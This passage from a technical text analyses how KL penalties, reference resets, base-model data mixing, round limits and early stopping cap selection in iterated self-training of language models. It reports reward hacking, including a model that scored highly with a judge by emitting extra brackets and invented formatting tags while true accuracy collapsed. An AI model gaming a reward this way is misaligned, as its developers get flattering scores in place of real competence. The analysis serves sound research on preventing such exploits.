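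$$p_{t+1}(y)\propto p_t(y)^{\frac{b_1}{b_1+b_0}}\;p_0(y)^{\frac{b_0}{b_1+b_0}}\;e^{r(y)/(b_1+b_0)}$$

If the latest model has the form $p_0(y)\,e^{s_t r(y)}$, rescaled, then so does the next one, with

$$s_{t+1}=\frac{b_1 s_t+1}{b_1+b_0}$$

Setting $s_{t+1}=s_t$ gives $s=1/b_0$. The penalty toward the latest model drops out, so it affects how fast the loop converges but not where it ends. Each round multiplies the gap to $1/b_0$ by $b_1/(b_1+b_0)$. With no base penalty, the tilt grows by $1/b_1$ every round and never converges.

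| Round | Tilt with $b_1=0.5$, $b_0=0.5$ | Tilt with $b_1=5$, $b_0=0.5$ | Tilt with $b_1=5$, $b_0=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.50 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 1.23 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 2.00 | 1.98 | 10.0 |
| Limit | 2 | 2 | None |

The last two columns are hard to tell apart for the first three rounds, so a short experiment would not show which of the two loops has a limit.

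With $b_0=0.5$, the three-output example ends at 82.5% A, 15.0% B and 2.5% C. The expected reward is 0.558, barely above the base model's 0.532. A weaker penalty allows more reward and more drift. With $b_0=0.05$, C ends at 85.5%, so a base penalty guarantees a cap, but the cap can be far from the base model.

The cap also holds for outputs that the base model almost never writes. If $\mu_0$ is the base model's expected reward and $r_*$ is the highest reward, no output becomes more than $e^{(r_*-\mu_0)/b_0}$ times as probable as it was at the start. This factor is 2.6 for $b_0=0.5$ and 108 for $b_0=0.1$. Suppose C were an exploit with a base probability of one in a million, and A's base probability were adjusted to keep the total at 1. At $b_0=0.1$, C would settle at about 55 in a million, whereas in the plain reward-weighted loop it would overtake B in round 52.

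The penalty toward the latest model still has a practical use. To carry out the round by weighted fine-tuning, developers sample from $p_t$ and give each output the weight

$$w(y)=\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)-b_0\log\big(p_t(y)/p_0(y)\big)}{b_1+b_0}\right)$$

This contains the importance correction $p_0/p_t$ raised to the power $b_0/(b_1+b_0)$. If the latest model makes an answer 145 times as probable as the base model does, the full correction divides the answer's weight by 145. With equal penalties ($b_1=b_0$) the divisor is 12, and with $b_1=9b_0$ it is 1.6. The loop takes longer to converge, but a few extreme weights no longer dominate each batch.

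RAFT's optional penalty subtracts the same kind of term from the reward. But RAFT then ranks the answers, so the one with the higher penalized reward always wins, however small the difference. If each round were carried out exactly, the model would overshoot the target and keep moving around it instead of settling.

### Resetting the reference

In practice, the reference model has often already been trained beyond the base model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as usually the instruction-tuned model that training starts from, but sometimes a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning. If a developer starts each new stage from the last checkpoint and measures the penalty from there, the penalty applies to drift within each stage but not to the total drift from the base model.

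Some methods deliberately reset the reference. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps a KL penalty to preserve entropy and discourage overfitting to spurious rewards. As training goes on, the penalty comes to dominate the loss and the updates shrink, so the method resets the reference and restarts the optimizer each time. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives the same reason for resets in a method called ProRL. It reports that standard training on checkable rewards stalls after a few hundred steps because the model has moved away from a fixed reference.

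In the recursion, a base penalty should eventually make training stall, because the penalty and the reward cancel out at the target. Each reset raises the limit by another $1/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the penalty coefficient, so with repeated resets the penalty limits how fast the model moves away from the base model but not how far it can go.

Whether that is a loss depends on why training stalled. With a pass/fail reward and a coefficient of 0.1, the target multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. A problem that the base model solves once in a thousand attempts is solved 96% of the time under the target. If training stalls well below that, the model has probably drifted in ways that earn no reward, such as changes of style, and the penalty for this drift leaves less room for changes that would raise the reward. A reset then lets training continue, but it also permanently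 removes the penalty for that drift.

Results with resets are mixed. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarize forum posts and used a separate, larger reward model to compare their summaries with reference summaries. Resets raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. They also helped the 2.8-billion Pythia model and the smaller of two Qwen 2.5 models, but not the larger one (82.5% without resets, 82.0% with them). On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, resets did better than an ordinary KL penalty at one of three model sizes and worse at the other two. At 3 billion parameters, the win rate was 49.2% with resets and 52.8% without.

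Other developers drop the penalty altogether. Ackermann and colleagues cite the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams as having done so with rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team kept the penalty for stability. *Scaling Up RL* suggests that the argument for dropping it applies mostly to models that have not yet had supervised fine-tuning.

### What the penalty costs

Another experiment by Ackermann and colleagues shows how much the usefulness of a KL penalty depends on the reward. They trained two Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K with GRPO, using two ways of scoring correctness. One was a rule that compared the final answer with the known one, and the other was a 1.5-billion-parameter judge model that rated each solution from 1 to 5. The table gives true accuracy on test problems, in percent.

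| Reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

With the reliable rule, the penalty lowered the smaller model's result by eight points, averaged over three runs. With the judge, the larger model fell from 37.5% to 1.9% when trained without a penalty, and the penalty prevented this drop. The judge had access to the correct answer but still gave high scores to outputs full of extra brackets and invented formatting tags.

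Gradient regularization, in the last column, subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the reward's gradient from the objective and does not measure distance from any reference. The penalty steers training toward flat regions, as resets do. The gradient is also zero at a model that always gives the top-scoring output, so in exact terms the penalty does not cap selection. Its success here suggests that the path training takes through the parameters can matter as much as the distance it covers. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the penalty could favour a flat region where the reward is wrong, although they did not see this happen.

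A KL penalty also restrains changes that nobody objects to. Replacing wrong answers with right ones moves the model away from the base model, and an ordinary penalty charges for that. In Huang and colleagues' GRPO runs on MATH, a strong penalty severely limited the gain in reward. They therefore propose a conditional KL penalty, which compares only the distributions of correct answers:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^{+}\,\|\,p_0^{+})$$

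Here $p^{+}$ and $p_0^{+}$ are the latest model and the base model, each restricted to answers that pass. To estimate the penalty's gradient, they take the logarithm of $p/p_0$ for every passing sample, subtract the average over the passing samples, and penalize what remains. Wrong answers are not penalized. If two correct solutions both become three times as probable, the penalty is zero, but if only one does, the difference is penalized.

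Exact rounds with a pass/fail reward keep the proportions among passing answers fixed, so in theory the conditional penalty doesn't reduce reward. In practice it still lowered reward somewhat, because real models share parameters between answers. Over 20 passes through MATH, a conditional penalty with a coefficient of 1 preserved the distribution of correct answers about as well as an ordinary penalty with a coefficient of 0.3, and accuracy was consistently higher. The conditional penalty protects more against drift and lost variety than against a bad verifier, because it treats wrong answers that always pass as correct and preserves their share among passing answers too.

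### Mixing in base-model samples

Data mixing needs no penalty and no access to the base model's probabilities, only samples from it. Suppose that a share $m$ of each round's training data consists of filtered or weighted outputs from the latest model, and the remaining $1-m$ comes from the base model without any filter. An exact round then gives

$$p_{t+1}(y)=(1-m)\,p_0(y)+m\,\frac{p_t(y)\,w(y)}{Z_t}$$

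where $Z_t$ is the latest model's average weight. At the point where the model stops changing, we can solve for $p(y)$:

$$p(y)=\frac{(1-m)\,p_0(y)}{1-m\,w(y)/Z}$$

$Z$ is now the average weight under this final model, and its value is whatever makes the probabilities sum to one. The table below shows where the three-output example ends when the weight is the reward. In the last column, C's base probability is one in a million instead of 1%, and A's is higher to make up the difference.

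| Filtered share $m$ | A | B | C | Expected reward | C, starting from one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80.5% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 0.567 | 5.5 in a million |
| 0.7 | 53.5% | 13.0% | 33.4% | 0.706 | 32% |
| 0.9 | 18.0% | 4.5% | 77.5% | 0.901 | 77% |

Mixing therefore caps selection by stopping the loop short of the reward-maximizing model. But the cap is weak at $m=0.9$. Even though a tenth of the data comes from the base model in every round, C ends up more than 77 times as probable as it was.

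Mixing keeps the probability of every output at or above $1-m$ times its base probability, whatever the filter does, so the probability of A never falls below 9% when $m=0.9$. A small KL penalty provides no comparable lower bound. At $b_0=0.05$, the probability of A falls to 0.3%. Developers need a lower bound if they worry that the model will forget how to do other things, but guarding against a rare exploit requires an upper bound on the exploit's probability.

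A KL penalty keeps the model closer to the base model for the same expected reward, because the tilted distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the base of any distribution with that reward. The mixed loop with $m=0.9$ reaches an expected reward of 0.901 at a KL divergence of 3.1 nats, whereas a tilted model reaches the same reward at about 2.7 nats.

### A threshold known from population genetics

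The last column of the table shows that a rare C stays rare at $m=0.5$, but at $m=0.7$ it ends up with almost a third of the probability, however rare it was at the start.

Biologists have studied the same equation since *A simple model for the balance between selection and mutation* (Kingman, 1978) used it to describe the distribution of fitness in a large population. In each generation, a fixed share of the population mutates and receives a new fitness drawn from a fixed distribution, and the rest reproduce in proportion to their fitness. The mutants correspond to the base-model samples. *Kingman's model with random mutation probabilities* (2020) describes the outcome as a globally stable equilibrium, which the population reaches from any initial distribution. Developers can therefore introduce mixing late in self-training and still reach the same final model as if they had mixed from the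 start, provided that exact rounds continue for long enough.

Dereich and Mörters (2012), in *Emergence of condensation in Kingman's model of selection and mutation*, give the condition for the abrupt change, which they call condensation. In the notation of the loop, with the highest weight scaled to 1, the top-scoring outputs take over a share of

$$1-(1-m)\sum_{y\,\neq\,\text{top}}\frac{p_0(y)}{1-w(y)}$$

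whenever this is positive, even if their base probability is close to zero. Otherwise they stay rare. In the one-in-a-million case, the sum is $0.91/0.5+0.09/0.2=2.27$, so the change comes at $m=0.56$. Dereich and Mörters treat fitness as continuous, but a finite set of outputs with a very rare best one behaves almost the same way.

Whether a given mixture is risky depends on the sum in the formula, to which each ordinary output contributes its base probability divided by its shortfall from the top weight. If ordinary outputs score nearly as high as the best one, the sum is large and a small share of base-model data is enough to keep an exploit rare. If the exploit scores far above everything else, the sum is close to 1 and the exploit takes over at almost any share of filtered data.

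### Guarantees for curated data

Ferbach and colleagues analyse mixing when people choose one image among $K$. They write the proportions with a ratio $\lambda$, which is $m/(1-m)$ in the notation used here. Starting from the reference distribution, every later round satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]\ge\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[e^{r}]+\frac{\lambda}{(1+\lambda)^3}\cdot\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_0}(e^{r})}{e^{r_*}}$$

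This is their Theorem 2.3, which guarantees that some of the improvement remains after mixing. The fraction containing $\lambda$ equals $m(1-m)^2$, which is largest when a third of the data is curated. The actual gain keeps growing as the curated share rises past a third, so the theorem is of little use for loops that rely mostly on curated data. The bound is loose even where it applies. In the three-output example with $m=0.5$ and very many images to choose from, it guarantees that the average of $e^r$ rises by at least 0.002, while the actual rise is 0.033.

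Theorem 2.4 limits the drift. If $\lambda<1/(K-1)$, then in every round

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,p_0)\le-\log\big(1-\lambda(K-1)\big)$$

Curation multiplies an output's probability by less than $K$. So if every output is at most $c$ times as probable as under the reference, then after the next round every output is less than $(1-m)+mKc$ times as probable as under the reference. When $mK<1$, repeating this calculation converges to $(1-m)/(1-mK)$, and the logarithm of this limit is the bound in the theorem.

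So the condition is that the curated share stays below $1/K$. With four images to choose from, as on Midjourney, that means less than 25%. At 20%, the divergence stays below 1.39 nats and no image becomes more than four times as probable.

The theorem does not account for how strong people's preferences are, so its condition is stricter than necessary. With the rewards from the example, $e^r$ for C is only 1.59 times the base average, so no round can multiply C's probability by more than 1.59, even when $K$ is very large. With this factor, the same argument caps C's probability for any curated share below 63%. At a 50% share, the cap is 2.4 times C's base probability, and the actual limit is 2.3 times.

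Ferbach and colleagues tested mixing in real data on two artificial datasets and on CIFAR-10. On the artificial datasets, training only on curated samples collapsed the model onto one cluster of points, while using half real data kept all the clusters and put more probability on the preferred one. For CIFAR-10, they used a classifier's confidence to curate a third of the training data. The average reward rose and then levelled off, as the fixed point predicts. If they selected one image from each group, the groups had 20 images, and the KL theorem would cover only curated shares below 5%, so training was probably stable beyond the range the theorem covers.

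Base data protects less well against malicious users. In Wei and Zhang's version of the reward guarantee, the lower bound falls below the starting level if malicious users' preferences oppose those of ordinary users. The possible loss grows with the share of malicious choices and shrinks as the share of real data grows, so mixing in real data limits the damage but does not rule it out.

### Keeping all earlier data

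In another common arrangement, developers add each round's filtered samples to all the data collected before and train on the whole collection. Wei and Zhang list such cumulative datasets among the proposed remedies for model collapse, the degradation of models trained on their own outputs.

If all batches have the same size, the base model's samples make up half the data after one round, a third after two and $1/(t+1)$ after $t$. The round becomes

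$$p_t=p_{t-1}+\frac{1}{t+1}\left(\frac{p_{t-1}\,w}{Z_{t-1}}-p_{t-1}\right)$$

Each new batch moves the model by a smaller fraction than the last, but the sum $\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14+\dots$ has no upper limit, so the steps still add up to unlimited selection. Among models with positive probability on C, only the one that always answers C stays unchanged under this loop.

With the reward as the weight, the delay is so long that the missing cap doesn't matter in practice. C's probability after ten rounds is 4.4%, compared with 48.7% in the plain loop. C overtakes B around round 3,200 instead of round 10, and takes on the order of 90 million rounds to reach 90%.

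A rank-based filter shortens the delay. Under best-of-2, C's probability reaches one half after roughly 200 rounds with accumulated data, compared with round 7 without it. With accumulated data, a rare output's probability grows in proportion to the number of rounds instead of doubling each round.

Developers who want a true cap can keep the collection and give the base-model samples a fixed share of each training batch, which restores the mixing equation for those samples. Accumulation can also lower quality, as in the I-SHEEP experiment, because old batches come from weaker models.

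### A fixed number of rounds

Stopping after $T$ exact rounds limits the tilt to $T$. If each round weights outputs by $e^r$, two rounds give the same model that the two-penalty loop converges to with $b_0=0.5$. If each round instead keeps the top fraction $q$ of outputs, no output's probability rises by more than a factor of $q^{-T}$ after $T$ rounds. Harm that the reward does not measure can grow by at most the same factor, as with a quantilizer.

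This makes a round limit easy to plan. If the developers accept a factor of 100, they can keep the top 10% for two rounds or the top half for six. They need no penalty coefficient, stored base model or base-model data, and the limit holds even if the reward is wrong.

A round limit works only if the count includes every round of selection. A team that takes a model from an earlier project and trains it for two more rounds with the same reward has to add the earlier rounds. Selection when the model is in use also counts, so a top-10% filter followed by a best-of-10 choice can raise an output's probability by up to a factor of 100. A round limit also doesn't restrict drift within a round. A single round that keeps one output in 10,000 allows more drift than thirteen rounds that each keep half.

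In practice, stopping early often gives up little of the improvement, since most of the gain in Singh and colleagues' experiments came in the first round.

### Stopping on a validation score

Many developers measure the reward on held-out prompts after every round and stop when it no longer rises. Singh and colleagues also take this measurement within each round.

This detects overfitting but not a flaw in the reward itself. When Ackermann and colleagues trained with the judge model and no penalty, the judge's score rose sharply while true accuracy peaked early. ReST's later Grow steps showed a milder form of the same problem.

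The rule works better if it requires a minimum improvement. In the earlier example of a noisy verifier, the pass rate rises by only 0.02 percentage points in round 4, just after true accuracy has peaked, so a rule that requires at least 0.1 points would stop there. This works because the verifier reliably rejects ordinary mistakes and passes the flawed answers only slightly more often than correct ones. When an exploit scores much higher than honest work, as with the judge, no minimum improvement will help.

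A better stopping signal is one that training does not optimize. The obvious choice is to check a sample of answers by hand, but this can miss small drops in accuracy. With 1,000 checked answers, an accuracy near 97% has a margin of error of about one percentage point. In the noisy-verifier example, accuracy does not fall two points below its peak until round 19.

Average accuracy can also hide a decline on harder questions. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH with a rule-based reward and no regularization, they split the test questions into five groups by how well the base model did on them. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest group and fell on the other four. They also found that the gradient norm increased as a model began to exploit the judge. Tracking the norm requires no labels, but it would miss an exploit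 in a flat region.

Early stopping does not fully replace a penalty, even though the two are equivalent in exact rounds. All the AlpacaFarm runs used early stopping based on the win rate in training, but adding a KL penalty still raised the win rates of the three model sizes from 12.8%, 21.7% and 44.2% to 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8%. These runs used GRPO, so the comparison may not carry over exactly to filtered fine-tuning.

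### The remedies against a noisy verifier

The table shows outcomes for the original noisy verifier, which accepts 95% of sound answers, and for a stricter one that accepts only 50%, with everything else unchanged. The rows for the penalty and for mixing give the limit after unlimited exact rounds.

| Remedy | Sound, 95% accepted | Flawed, 95% accepted | Sound, 50% accepted | Flawed, 50% accepted |
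|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, after 200 rounds | 1.3% | 98.7% | under 0.01% | over 99.9% |
| Stop after three rounds | 97.8% | 2.2% | 86.5% | 13.4% |
| KL penalty of 0.1 toward the base model | 97.1% | 2.9% | 27.0% | 72.6% |
| Half unfiltered base-model samples | 73.0% | 1.6% | 49.5% | 24.7% |
| Half base-model samples that passed the filter once | 95.4% | 2.1% | 79.8% | 15.7% |

With the first verifier, the KL penalty keeps nearly all of the benefit. The pass rates of sound answers and ordinary mistakes differ by 0.9, which becomes a factor of about 8,100 under the penalty. Flawed answers have an advantage of 0.04, which becomes a factor of 1.5. With the second verifier, their advantage is 0.49, and their odds increase by a factor of 134 under the same penalty. The penalty doesn't depend on which answers are wrong, so it protects the model only against errors that earn a small reward.

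Unfiltered base-model samples put ordinary mistakes back into every round, and about a quarter of the final model's answers here are such mistakes. Filtering the base-model samples once removes most of these mistakes and still leaves a fixed reference. ReST does something similar by keeping original data that meets the threshold in the mixture.

Stopping after three rounds gives the best result with both verifiers, but only because three happens to suit this example. After ten rounds with the stricter verifier, 95% of the answers are flawed. Developers would have to know when to stop, whereas the results with the penalty and the mixtures stay the same however long the loop runs.
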